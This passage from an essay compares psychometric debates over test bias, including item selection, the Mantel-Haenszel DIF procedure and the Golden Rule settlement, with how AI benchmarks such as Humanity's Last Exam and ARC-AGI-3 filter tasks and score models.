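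In 1932 he still believed that environment would never fully explain racial gaps in scores. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he later moved towards environmental explanations, as scientific opinion did.

Testers have a practical answer to the charge that they treat sex differences unlike class and race differences. Some items favor one sex and some the other, so a test maker can balance them and still have plenty of good items. Class and race differences mostly favor the same groups, and removing every item that shows one might leave hardly any test. Brothers and sisters also grow up in the same homes, which makes a large sex difference on one item look more like a quirk of that item. These are decent reasons, but they explain why a gap is hard to remove and not why it exists.

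The more important reply, made by the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), is that a test should be judged for bias by how well it predicts things outside the test, such as school grades and job performance. If Black and white students with the same score go on to get the same grades, the test is not understating what either group will achieve. Jensen concluded that this was roughly true for American-born English speakers of all races. He added that the same items were hard for both groups, and that Black Americans did slightly better on verbal tests than on non-verbal ones, whereas they would have done worse on verbal tests if unfamiliar words caused the gap. Comparing children of the same socioeconomic level reduced the average gap only from about 15 points to 12.

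This has held up fairly well as a statistical claim. Jensen (1987), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, pointed to a National Academy of Sciences panel that had reached the same main conclusions. Even Stephen Jay Gould, in a hostile review for The New York Review of Books, was sure that Jensen was right about bias in the technical sense. Gould objected that most people mean something else by the word. They want to know whether a lower average reflects worse schools and fewer chances, and a test can reflect those disadvantages even if it predicts grades equally well for everyone. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard argued that bias in the tests can't explain away the gap, but that the evidence doesn't show the tests are free of bias.

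Prediction is the right kind of evidence because the tester doesn't control the outcome. But it can mislead when the outcome has the same fault as the test. If a school teaches some children badly, they may do poorly both on the test and in their grades, and the prediction will look fair. Prediction also doesn't answer all of the critics' argument. Terman and Merrill removed the items with large sex differences because they seemed unfair, without first having to show that those items predicted worse. If testers had applied Jensen's standard to sex as well, some of those items might have stayed.

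### Three attempts to change the gap

If test results depended only on the choice of items, a test maker could produce any gap between groups and still have a useful test. Two groups of researchers tried to do roughly this.

Allison Davis, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago, and the psychologist Kenneth Eells believed that ordinary tests underrated working-class children by asking about middle-class words and experiences. In 1953 they published the Davis-Eells Games. An examiner read everything aloud, so the children didn't have to read, and the problems used cartoon-like drawings of everyday situations. Davis and Eells clearly hoped that class differences would shrink. School studies later in the 1950s found that the differences mostly remained, with middle-class children still ahead by about as much as on conventional tests. Scores on the Games also predicted school achievement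 less well than conventional test scores did.

This result should carry considerable weight, because the test's makers had wide freedom in choosing items and still did not get the answer they expected and wanted. It shows that the class gap was not simply a matter of bookish vocabulary. The gap need not have been inborn, though, since growing up poor may affect how children handle pictured problems as well as printed ones.

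Robert Williams, a Black psychologist in St. Louis, went much further in 1972. His Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity had 100 multiple-choice items on words and expressions familiar to Black Americans. He gave it to 100 Black and 100 white high-school students. The Black students averaged about 87 correct and the white students about 51, which shows that the choice of items can reverse a gap between groups.

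In 1977 the psychologists Joseph Matarazzo and Arthur Wiens gave Williams's test and a standard adult intelligence test to 17 Black and 116 white police applicants. The Black applicants did better on Williams's test, but scores on it had almost no relation to scores on the standard test. Critics of standard tests could reasonably object that this proves nothing, since the standard test is the one in dispute. Even so, Williams's test lacked other support. It was a good test of one vocabulary, but to defend it as a measure of general intelligence, he would have needed evidence that high scorers learned faster or did better at something besides knowing those expressions. Williams could choose the gap between groups because he gave up most of the constraints that had limited Davis and Eells.

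In the third case, nobody intended to change anything. Jay Rosner, who ran the foundation of the test-preparation company Princeton Review, argued in the early 2000s that the SAT, a college admission test, preserved racial gaps through its ordinary quality control. The publisher tries out new questions on real candidates before counting them, and keeps a question if candidates with high total scores tend to get it right. Since white candidates have higher totals on average, Rosner reasoned, a question on which Black candidates do better will look faulty and drop out, even if nobody considers race. He reported that white candidates did better on virtually every question in the tests he examined.

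The mechanism is real, and a small calculation gives its size. Suppose two groups differ by one standard deviation on the total score. Take three questions that are equally good at separating strong from weak candidates within each group, with a correlation of 0.40 between question and total. On one the higher-scoring group is ahead by 0.4 standard deviations, on another the groups are equal, and on the last the lower-scoring group is ahead by 0.4. Pooling all the candidates, as a test maker normally would, gives these correlations (treating the answers as continuous scores for simplicity):

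| Who does better on the question | Groups of equal size | Lower-scoring group is 10% of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring group | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Lower-scoring group | 0.26 | 0.35 |

With groups of equal size, a cutoff of 0.30 would remove only the question that favours the lower-scoring group, although it is just as good as the others within each group. When that group makes up a tenth of the candidates, all three questions pass. The effect on any single question is then weak, but a publisher who keeps only the questions with the highest correlations from a large pool would still tend to choose those that reproduce the existing gap.

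Rosner was right about the direction of the effect, but he probably overstated how much of the gap the procedure can explain. He observed that virtually every question favoured the same group, but most fair questions would do so too if the two groups differed in some broad ability, for whatever reason. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to look at the questions that the publisher tried out and discarded. If the gap was clearly smaller across all the questions tried than in the final test, selection had widened it.

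A test maker can also reduce the problem by computing the correlations within each group. Publishers later adopted a related method, screening for differential item functioning, which compares people from different groups who have the same overall score. A 1984 legal settlement with the Golden Rule insurance company used the cruder method of favouring items with smaller raw gaps between groups. Both methods only choose among items that have already been written. If the whole pool is biased towards one group, a screen based on the total score will not detect that bias, because the total score shares it.

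## Choosing and filtering the tasks

Terman moved tasks between age levels until average children scored 100. Makers of AI benchmarks also choose tasks by how test-takers do on them. Some keep the tasks that current models fail, while others keep those that people pass or those that best separate one model from another. They also favor tasks that a program can mark or that somebody has already written, because these are easier to use. Each of these criteria tends to push scores in a predictable direction.

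### Tasks that are easy to mark or already exist

Automatic marking is cheap and keeps the marker's opinion out of the score. It also rules out most work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as planning a research programme. (The evaluator METR likewise built its task suite mostly from tasks that a program can score.)

Choosing tasks that can be marked exactly probably favours the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzle benchmarks, argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and it provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Companies use that feedback to train models on huge numbers of problems. A test maker who needs exact answers is therefore choosing from the kind of task that companies find easiest to train on, so the score will tend to overstate how well the model does in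 the field as a whole.

Existing tasks also tend to raise scores, because a model may have been trained on them or on similar ones. The foundation's older puzzles are grids of coloured cells, stored as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt gave no colours and did not name the benchmark. The official test puzzles were private, so this doesn't show that the model had memorized any answers. But the puzzles were meant to test models on a new kind of problem, and they no longer do that for a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

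The foundation set up a studio to create new games for ARC-AGI-3. One check on novelty was whether a single program could solve two games while being no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

### Tasks that current models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark with a difficulty filter, a rule that keeps an item only if chosen models fail it or chosen people pass it. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from Biblical Hebrew to hummingbird tendons. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized the benchmark, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed.

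Contributors first had to try each question on leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organizers' later *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Expert reviewers and the organizers chose the final set from those.

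The article gives launch scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. The filter had already removed nearly every question these four models could answer, and the article acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design".

The scores weren't zero because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its true score is 75%. A filter that runs the model once and keeps the questions it misses will keep the 200 it always gets wrong and about 50 of the uncertain ones. If the model then takes the resulting 250-question test, it will get about 25 right, or 10%.

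The filter also affects how overconfident the models appear. The researchers asked each model how confident it was in its answers and found that the models were badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 73 to 89% at launch. Some of this overconfidence must come from the way the questions were selected. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. If the filter keeps only the 100 misses and the model repeats its answers, it will look 90% confident and 0% accurate. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the measured overconfidence, because DeepSeek R1, which played no part in the filtering, had an error of 73%.

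The low accuracy probably reflects how hard the questions were for that whole generation of models, and not just for the few used in the filter. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the benchmark, scored 7.8%. Neither did much better than the models in the filter, as both should have if the filter had merely selected questions that those few models happened to get wrong. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%.

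The launch scores therefore support the claim that specialists could write thousands of questions that leading models failed. They don't show what share of expert-level questions the models could answer, though the discarded attempts suggest it was fairly large. Only about 19% of attempts produced a question that the models failed. This doesn't give the models' accuracy, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and a right answer from any one model was enough to reject an exact-answer question. Still, most attempts to find questions that models would fail were unsuccessful, even though contributors could win a share of $500,000 in prizes. Someone who expected models to be strong could have presented that as the main result.

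The comparison with people also needs care. The article describes a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but that frontier is the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 specialists, each writing about their own field. No single expert could answer most of these questions. The gap can still be real, but it is between one model and a large group of specialists.

### Why designers filter by difficulty

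The organizers had a good reason for their filter. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older, widely used test of academic knowledge, and scores that close to the maximum leave little room to measure differences between models.

Dropping easy questions can make the difference between two models clearer and reduce the marking. For example, two models might both solve the same 900 easy questions in a pool of 1,000. If the first solves 50 of the other 100 and the second solves 80, their total scores are 95% and 98%, but their scores on the hard questions are 50% and 80%. Using only the hard questions also leaves the evaluator a tenth as many answers to mark.

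This is a good reason to use the test to compare models or track progress, but not to read the score as a percentage of human expertise. Much of the confusion over difficult benchmarks arises because readers interpret scores this way when the tests were designed for comparison. Designers sometimes encourage this, as with the name "Humanity's Last Exam".

### What a difficulty filter does to answer keys

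A model's answer can differ from the answer key because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. Keeping only the questions where the two differ doesn't separate these cases, so it retains nearly all the questions with wrong keys and discards most of the sound ones.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and that a filter keeps only the questions models fail. If models never match a wrong key, all 50 pass the filter. If they also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those pass too. Filtering alone has then raised the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

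In general, if a share e of the candidates have wrong keys and the models fail a share f of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys in the retained set is

e / (e + (1 − e)f)

With e at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that the models fail | Wrong keys in the retained set |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |

The problem therefore gets worse as models improve. If questions were filtered against a model that fails only one sound question in twenty, about half of the "hard" ones would be faulty.

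The calculation overstates the problem in some cases. Models sometimes share the misconception behind a wrong answer key, so the filter rejects the question, and human reviewers can catch errors later. In Humanity's Last Exam, however, the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, because many of the questions were too specialized.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, give or take 3.7 points, according to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse blamed the incentive that the organizers had used to build the benchmark. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers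 are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The organizers disputed the size of the problem. In their own audits, students from leading US universities checked samples of 200 questions. After two rounds and some repairs, the organizers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. On a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, several reviewers together disagreed with about 18%. That rose to 25% if a question counted as faulty when only one reviewer disagreed, and both this method and its result are closer to FutureHouse's. The organizers also argued that some answers came from a contributor's own laboratory experience and might not appear in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option.

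These are reasonable points, and 29% is probably too high as an estimate of answers that are actually wrong. But the organizers' own figures are still high for an answer key, and they are about what the filter would produce. If models fail 20% of sound questions, error rates of 3.5%, 4.2% and 7.6% among the candidates become 15.4%, 18% and 29% after filtering. An error rate of a few percent seems quite plausible for research-level questions that nobody has fully checked. Prize money may have attracted some bad questions, but the filter would have raised the share of honest mistakes even without it.

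Wrong answer keys also limit the highest possible score. If 18% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, a perfect model will score 82%, and people may mistake the missing 18 points for a remaining weakness.

Item-total correlation, which can expose a faulty item, is little help when such a benchmark is new. If no model passes a question, there is no pattern of passes and failures to correlate with anything. A maker can instead look for questions on which several strong models agree on one answer and the key gives another, and pay a second expert to solve those from scratch. Checking only those questions would be one-sided, but here it would offset a filter that was already one-sided in the other direction. (With the coding benchmark SWE-bench, human reviewers removed unfair tasks only later, which led to SWE-bench Verified.)

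### Tasks that people can do

The ARC benchmarks are filtered to keep tasks that people can solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The first two versions used puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to work out the rule. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the second version's evaluation sets exclude any task that fewer than two people had solved. In May 2025 the best model on that test scored 3%.

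ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and a few controls, with no instructions, and must find out how the game works and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter with it. If fewer did, the game went back to its developer for changes.

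The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, much as an average IQ of 100 follows from Terman's. The figure describes the group as a whole and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. If only one person in five could finish a certain game, the chance that at least two out of ten would finish it would still be 62%. But six or more people solved many of the games, so the typical game was easier than that.

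At launch, the foundation contrasted this 100% with scores below 1% for leading models: 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. The two sides of the comparison come from different calculations. The human figure counts a game as solved if two people finished it. The models' score depends on how many actions they needed on each level:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

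with a cap for models that beat the human figure. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so people who gave up have no effect on it, while a model that gives up gets zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The test stops a model at about that point, partly to limit costs. The designers squared the ratio because they wanted to separate near-human play from clumsy play, and they counted actions because they didn't want to reward blind trial and error. Both are fair aims, but they make low scores look lower.

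If two out of ten people complete a game at the human baseline and the other eight make no progress, humans "can solve" the game, but their average score would be 20% under the rule used to score models.

The low launch score on ARC-AGI-3 was still informative. The games need no language or specialist knowledge, and successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, but leading models made almost no progress under the official setup. Filtering can only select such tasks if they exist, so the result showed that there were problems many ordinary people could solve quickly and the best models, tested that way, could not.

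It showed little about how common such problems were. The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and it makes a new version when models close the gap on the last one. A series designed this way will have low AI scores at each launch until no gap remains. Someone with the opposite expectation could collect tasks that models do well and people do badly, such as translating a paragraph into forty languages, and launch a benchmark on which people score below 1%.

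### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 later rose to 100%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported 0.43% and 0.18% for these two later models. In early July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on one setup in September and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November. It also lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best score had been 3% a year and a half earlier.

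The setup accounts for some of the rise. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries only the notes it chooses to write from one turn to the next. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features from the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. With its reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, far more than at maximum effort on the standard one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from an adapted setup.

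OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the standard setup held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for everyone made comparisons fair. It had found at launch that a specially built setup could raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and leave it at 0% on another. It didn't want to credit a model with its engineers' ingenuity.

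OpenAI seems right that a model can't show its full ability if it loses its earlier reasoning after each move. But the foundation was also right to want a setup that nobody had designed specifically for its games. Since September, the foundation has published both results, which is better than publishing only one.

Comparing scores across the two setups exaggerates progress. After GPT-6 came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had done this too, and says the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a rise of about 55 percentage points in two months. The best score on the standard setup rose from 0.5% at launch to 62.7% in September (assuming the setup itself stayed much the same), so the adapted setup can't explain most of the change.

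The launch score gave almost no information about how soon models would succeed. A model can score near zero whether it is far from understanding a game or only a small improvement away, and the squared formula pushes both scores towards zero. ARC Prize recognized part of this problem with ARC-AGI-2, when it treated scores below 5% as mostly noise. After GPT-6's results, it observed that models tended either to grasp a game's rules and then play about as efficiently as people, or not to grasp them at all. With that pattern, the average score can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply.

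Before launch, the designers also expected AI to remain less efficient than people, because even a model that could solve a game would need many more actions to explore it. They built that expectation into the score by counting actions. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra then used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed. This counts in favour of the benchmark. The selection of games made a low score likely for the models of early 2026, but later models could still do well enough to disprove the designers' hypothesis.

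### Tasks that separate models well

Evaluation makers can choose informative tasks by difficulty or by discrimination, which is how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. They usually estimate discrimination from the task's correlation with the total score, or from the ability that an item response theory (IRT) model infers from all the answers. Both methods count a model as strong if it does well on the existing pool of tasks.

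Suppose a pool has 70 knowledge questions and 30 planning questions. One model solves 56 of the knowledge questions and 9 of the planning questions, 65 in total. A second model solves 35 and 24, 59 in total. If most other models resemble one of these two, models that solve a planning question will tend to have lower totals, which will make all the planning questions look faulty. If the maker then drops them, even without looking at the models' names, the first model scores 80% and the second 50%, so the first model's lead grows from 6 points to 30.

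Rosner suspected the same mechanism in the SAT, with candidates in place of models. A broken question has low discrimination, but so does a sound question about something the rest of the pool barely covers, so a maker needs to read an item before dropping it. If the pool tests two abilities, the maker can also estimate discrimination separately for each.

Choosing whole benchmarks by their agreement with existing rankings has the same effect on a larger scale. A maker may discard a new benchmark that ranks a little-known model above the famous ones, and users may ignore it if it is released. Suppose the correlations between a set of new benchmarks and the accepted ranking are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, with an average of 0.45. If people adopt only the benchmarks with correlations above 0.6, the average among those in use will be 0.75, and nearly every test will seem to measure the same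 thing.

Some of the agreement that Desai and colleagues found between capability benchmarks could come from this kind of selection, though probably not all of it. Models with more computing power and better training often improve at many things together, and a test that ranks a tiny old model above every recent one usually does have a bug. Even so, people who choose tests because the results match the accepted rankings can't also cite that match as evidence for the rankings.

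### Shortened benchmarks and sensitivity to setup

A question's discrimination is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It matters most when benchmark makers use item response theory (IRT) to shorten a benchmark, keeping only the questions that give the most information about ability. Makers usually check that the short test reproduces the full scores, but only under the same setup they used to pick the questions.

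Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested twelve open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks under 26 setups, all of which an evaluator could defend. The setups differed in the order of the options, the wording and labels of the prompt, and how the answer was read. Some took the answer from the model's text, while others took the option the model gave the highest probability. The largest model from Google's Gemma family scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup. It came first when the options were labelled with letters, but a Qwen model overtook it when the same options were labelled with digits, regardless of their order.

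Parupudi called a question fragile for a model if the model got it right under some setups and wrong under others. The average question was fragile for 85% of the models. This rose to 96% among the 100 questions with the highest discrimination, the kind that a shortening method keeps. Across all the questions, discrimination and fragility had a modest correlation of 0.28, which is clearly above zero given the number of questions.

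Test makers who choose questions that are sensitive to ability will tend to get questions that are also sensitive to the test's setup, such as its wording. In the Rasch model, a question gives the most information about ability when the chance of success is around 50%, because a small difference in ability changes the chance most at that point. A small change in the setup also has its largest effect there. For example, if new wording makes questions easier by 0.2 units on the Rasch scale, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55% on a question of middling difficulty, but only from 95% to 96% on an easy one.

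The practical effect on rankings was smaller than the paper's title suggests. On the full set, four of the twelve models came first under at least one setup. That number averaged 5.1 with 100 randomly drawn questions and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating ones. Most of the extra instability therefore came from having fewer questions. Twelve models are also too few to measure discrimination precisely, so 64 of the 100 places in the short test depended on how the researcher broke ties. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters and the questions were multiple choice, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models or for other kinds of task.

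The fragile questions may do little harm in a short test that follows models over time under one fixed setup. But test makers who want to say which of two models is better should choose the questions under one group of setups and confirm the ranking under another.

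## Screening items for differences between groups

Difficulty and discrimination describe how an item works for test-takers as a whole. An item can have acceptable values for both and still be harder for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. For example, a good mathematician who has never seen a cricket match may get a mathematics problem about the rules of cricket wrong. Test makers call this differential item functioning (DIF). They have screened for it since the 1980s, mostly out of concern for minority candidates, and researchers now apply similar methods to AI models.

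### A gap in averages is not DIF

Suppose 150 city students and 150 rural students take a history test and a physics test. On one item in each test, 60% of the city students and 40% of the rural students give the right answer. The two gaps look identical until the tester sorts the students into three bands by their total score on each test:

| Total score | History item, city | History item, rural | Physics item, city | Physics item, rural |
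|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 |
| Middle | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| High | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 |
| All | 90 of 150 | 60 of 150 | 90 of 150 | 60 of 150 |

City and rural students in the same band do equally well on the physics item, so it shows no DIF. The overall gap arises because more city students have high totals. That gap may still be unjust, since city schools may have better physics teachers, but replacing the item would not fix that. On the history item, city students do 20 percentage points better than rural students with similar totals, so something about the item favours them.

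DIF is uniform when one group has the advantage at every level of ability, as with the history item, and non-uniform when the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. In IRT terms, the item's difficulty differs between the groups in uniform DIF, and its discrimination differs too in non-uniform DIF.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The usual way to measure DIF comes from medical statistics. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for comparing sick and healthy people. It combines the score bands into a single odds ratio, where the odds of success are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

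α = Σ(R₁F₀ / n) / Σ(F₁R₀ / n)

R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the reference group, usually the one the tester suspects has an advantage. F₁ and F₀ are the corresponding numbers for the other group, the focal group, and n is the number of people in the band. The tester calculates each fraction for every band and adds up the results.

For the history item, the low band adds 20 × 40 / 100 = 8 to the top of the formula and 10 × 30 / 100 = 3 to the bottom. The middle band adds 9 and 4, and the high band adds 8 and 3. The common odds ratio is 25/10 = 2.5, so a city student's odds of success are about two and a half times those of a rural student in the same band.

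The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American nonprofit that long produced the SAT, converts this ratio into an index:

index = −2.35 ln α

Here the index is −2.35 × ln 2.5, or about −2.15, and the minus sign means that the item favours the reference group. One unit on the index is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 60% chance of success. ETS sorts items into three categories:

| Category | Size of the index, ignoring its sign |
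|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | Anything between A and C |
| C, large | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 |

The history item's index has a standard error of about 0.59 and is 1.94 standard errors beyond 1. That passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the item belongs in category C, though it would narrowly fail a two-sided test. With the same percentages but only 15 students in each group, the standard error would be about 1.9, and the item would fall into category A because the index would not differ significantly from zero. An item may therefore be in category A because it is fair or because the tester had too few people to detect unfairness.

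The procedure can also miss non-uniform DIF. If city students got 20, 25 and 30 answers right in the three bands and rural students got 10, 25 and 40, the city students would be 20 percentage points ahead in the low band and 20 behind in the high band. The two gaps would cancel out, so the odds ratio would be exactly 1 and the index 0. Testers can detect non-uniform DIF by looking at each band separately, or by fitting a regression that lets the gap between the groups vary with total score.

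### Matching people on the test's own score

To compare people of equal ability, the tester needs a measure of ability. Normally the only one available is the total score on the same test, which includes any bias common to all the items.

Suppose each of 100 items is 10 percentage points harder for rural students than for city students who know just as much. A rural student who scores 60 knows as much as a city student who scores 70, but the tester compares the rural student with a city student who also scores 60. Those two do equally well on every item, so the index is zero for every item. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) make this argument in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* and quote Frederic Lord of ETS, who conceded that one could call such items "all equally biased or, conceivably, equally unbiased."

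With unequal biases, the tester measures roughly the difference between an item's own bias and the average bias of the test:

measured DIF ≈ bias of the item − average bias of all items

If 20 of the 100 items are 20 points harder for rural students and the other 80 are fair, the average bias is 4 points. The biased items therefore appear to be 16 points harder for rural students, and the fair ones 4 points easier. A tester can eliminate this false advantage on the fair items by removing the 20 worst items from the matching score and repeating the analysis.

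That works because most of the items were fair. If 60 items had the bias and 40 did not, the average bias would be 12 points. The biased items would look 8 points harder for rural students and the fair ones 12 points easier, so a tester who removed the items with the largest differences first would remove the fair ones. Recalculating from the same answers can't reveal this, so the tester needs outside evidence of ability, such as job performance or a different kind of test, which may have biases of its own.

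People's expectations can innocently affect how they interpret a DIF report, even when they accept every number in it. Someone who believes the test is basically fair will trust the total score and look for a few odd items, while someone who believes the whole test is slanted will consider a clean report worthless.

### When a DIF item belongs in the test

An item may also show DIF because it measures a part of the construct on which the groups really differ. Suppose an English test consists mostly of reading questions, and girls write better than boys who read equally well. The few writing questions will then show DIF in favour of girls. Dropping them would remove the DIF, but the test would no longer measure writing.

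Maeda and Lu found signs of this in 42,180 English and mathematics items that American students in grades 3 to 11 had taken between 2013 and 2023. For each of eight pairs of groups, they trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its wording, then identified the words that most affected the prediction. Words such as "summarize", "narrator" and "evidence" were associated with DIF in favour of girls, and "rounded", "decay" and "nearest" with DIF in favour of boys. Most of these words belong to the subjects the tests were supposed to cover. The words associated with DIF in favour of girls often came from writing items, which were a small part of the test.

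They concluded that many differences reflected minor topics that the designers had included on purpose. This is plausible, and it would explain why reviewers who read such items often can't say what is wrong with them. But predictions based on the words accounted for only 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and for as little as 4% between Native American and white students, the comparison with the least data. The analysis also left out the reading passages, and a word may only accompany the real cause. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron", which look much less like part of the subject, tended to go with DIF in favour of white students.

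The items had also passed through fairness guidelines before any student saw them, so the most biased ones were probably already gone. Only about 6% of the items reached an index of 1 in favor of either boys or girls. A less carefully screened pool might contain more clear bias.

Whether to keep an item with DIF depends on what the test is meant to measure. Difficult English in a mathematics problem is a fault if the tester wants to know whether a recent immigrant can do algebra, but it may be part of what a test of readiness for lectures in English should measure. The statistics can't show which is the case, so the tester should write down what the test is meant to measure before seeing which groups the items favour.

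### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents sued the state's insurance director and ETS, which wrote the exam. They argued that the exam discriminated against Black candidates and tested things that agents did not need to know. The parties settled in November 1984, before trial.

Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, reported the terms of the settlement. ETS had to identify the questions that at least 40% of each group (Black candidates, white candidates and all candidates together) answered correctly, and on which the Black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. It had to use these questions before any others when there were enough of them. Within each subject area, it also had to start with the questions that had the smallest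 gap between Black and white candidates.

This rule compares raw success rates without matching people on ability, and the size of a raw gap depends on more than bias. Suppose the typical members of two groups are one unit apart on the Rasch scale, and no item in the pool is biased. On a question of medium difficulty, 62% of one group and 38% of the other succeed, so the question fails the rule. On a much easier question, the rates are 95% and 88%, and it passes. A question of medium difficulty with half the discrimination also passes, with rates of 56% and 44%. Without other safeguards, the rule therefore favours questions that are easy or that separate strong and weak candidates poorly.

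Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow tried the procedure on SAT questions in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987). They concluded that it was ineffective at finding biased questions and could make a test less reliable and less valid. ETS's general counsel had already called inferring that a test was biased from different scores an "unwarranted inferential leap." In 1987 ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, said publicly that he had "made a mistake" in approving the settlement. By then legislators in several states had introduced bills to extend the rule to other tests.

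Shapiro, who had been Golden Rule's consultant, and two of its lawyers replied that the settlement made no assumption about bias. They argued that if two questions cover the same topic equally well, a licensing exam should use the one with the smaller racial gap, whatever its cause. They also objected that Linn and Drasgow had assumed a difference in underlying ability that nobody could demonstrate.

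Their data allow a partial check of both sides' claims. In 1985, before the new exams, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. By 1987, after allowing for education, Black candidates' pass rates on the general parts of the life and health exams had risen significantly, while white candidates' rates had hardly changed. But the average gap on individual questions shrank only modestly, from 10.7 percentage points across six older versions of the general life insurance paper to 8.9 points across three new ones. The questions correlated with the total score about as well as before, so the damage critics feared did not show up in Illinois.

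ETS had kept its usual standards for difficulty and discrimination and gave them priority over the settlement's rule, which probably explains both the modest effect and the lack of harm. The rule was a defensible way to choose between nearly interchangeable questions but a poor way to find biased ones, because it counted any large gap against a question and any small gap in its favor. A benchmark maker who chose the items on which two models score most alike would also get similar totals for both, however different the models were.

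ETS began using DIF screening in 1987, on insurance exams outside Illinois and on tests for teachers. Shapiro and colleagues considered this a poor substitute because of the matching problem, and because people at ETS still decided what to do with each item after an unspecified review. The review did leave room for opinion. The settlement removed that discretion by basing the decision on the raw gap, without requiring anyone to judge whether a question was fair.

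### Freedle's claim about hard SAT questions

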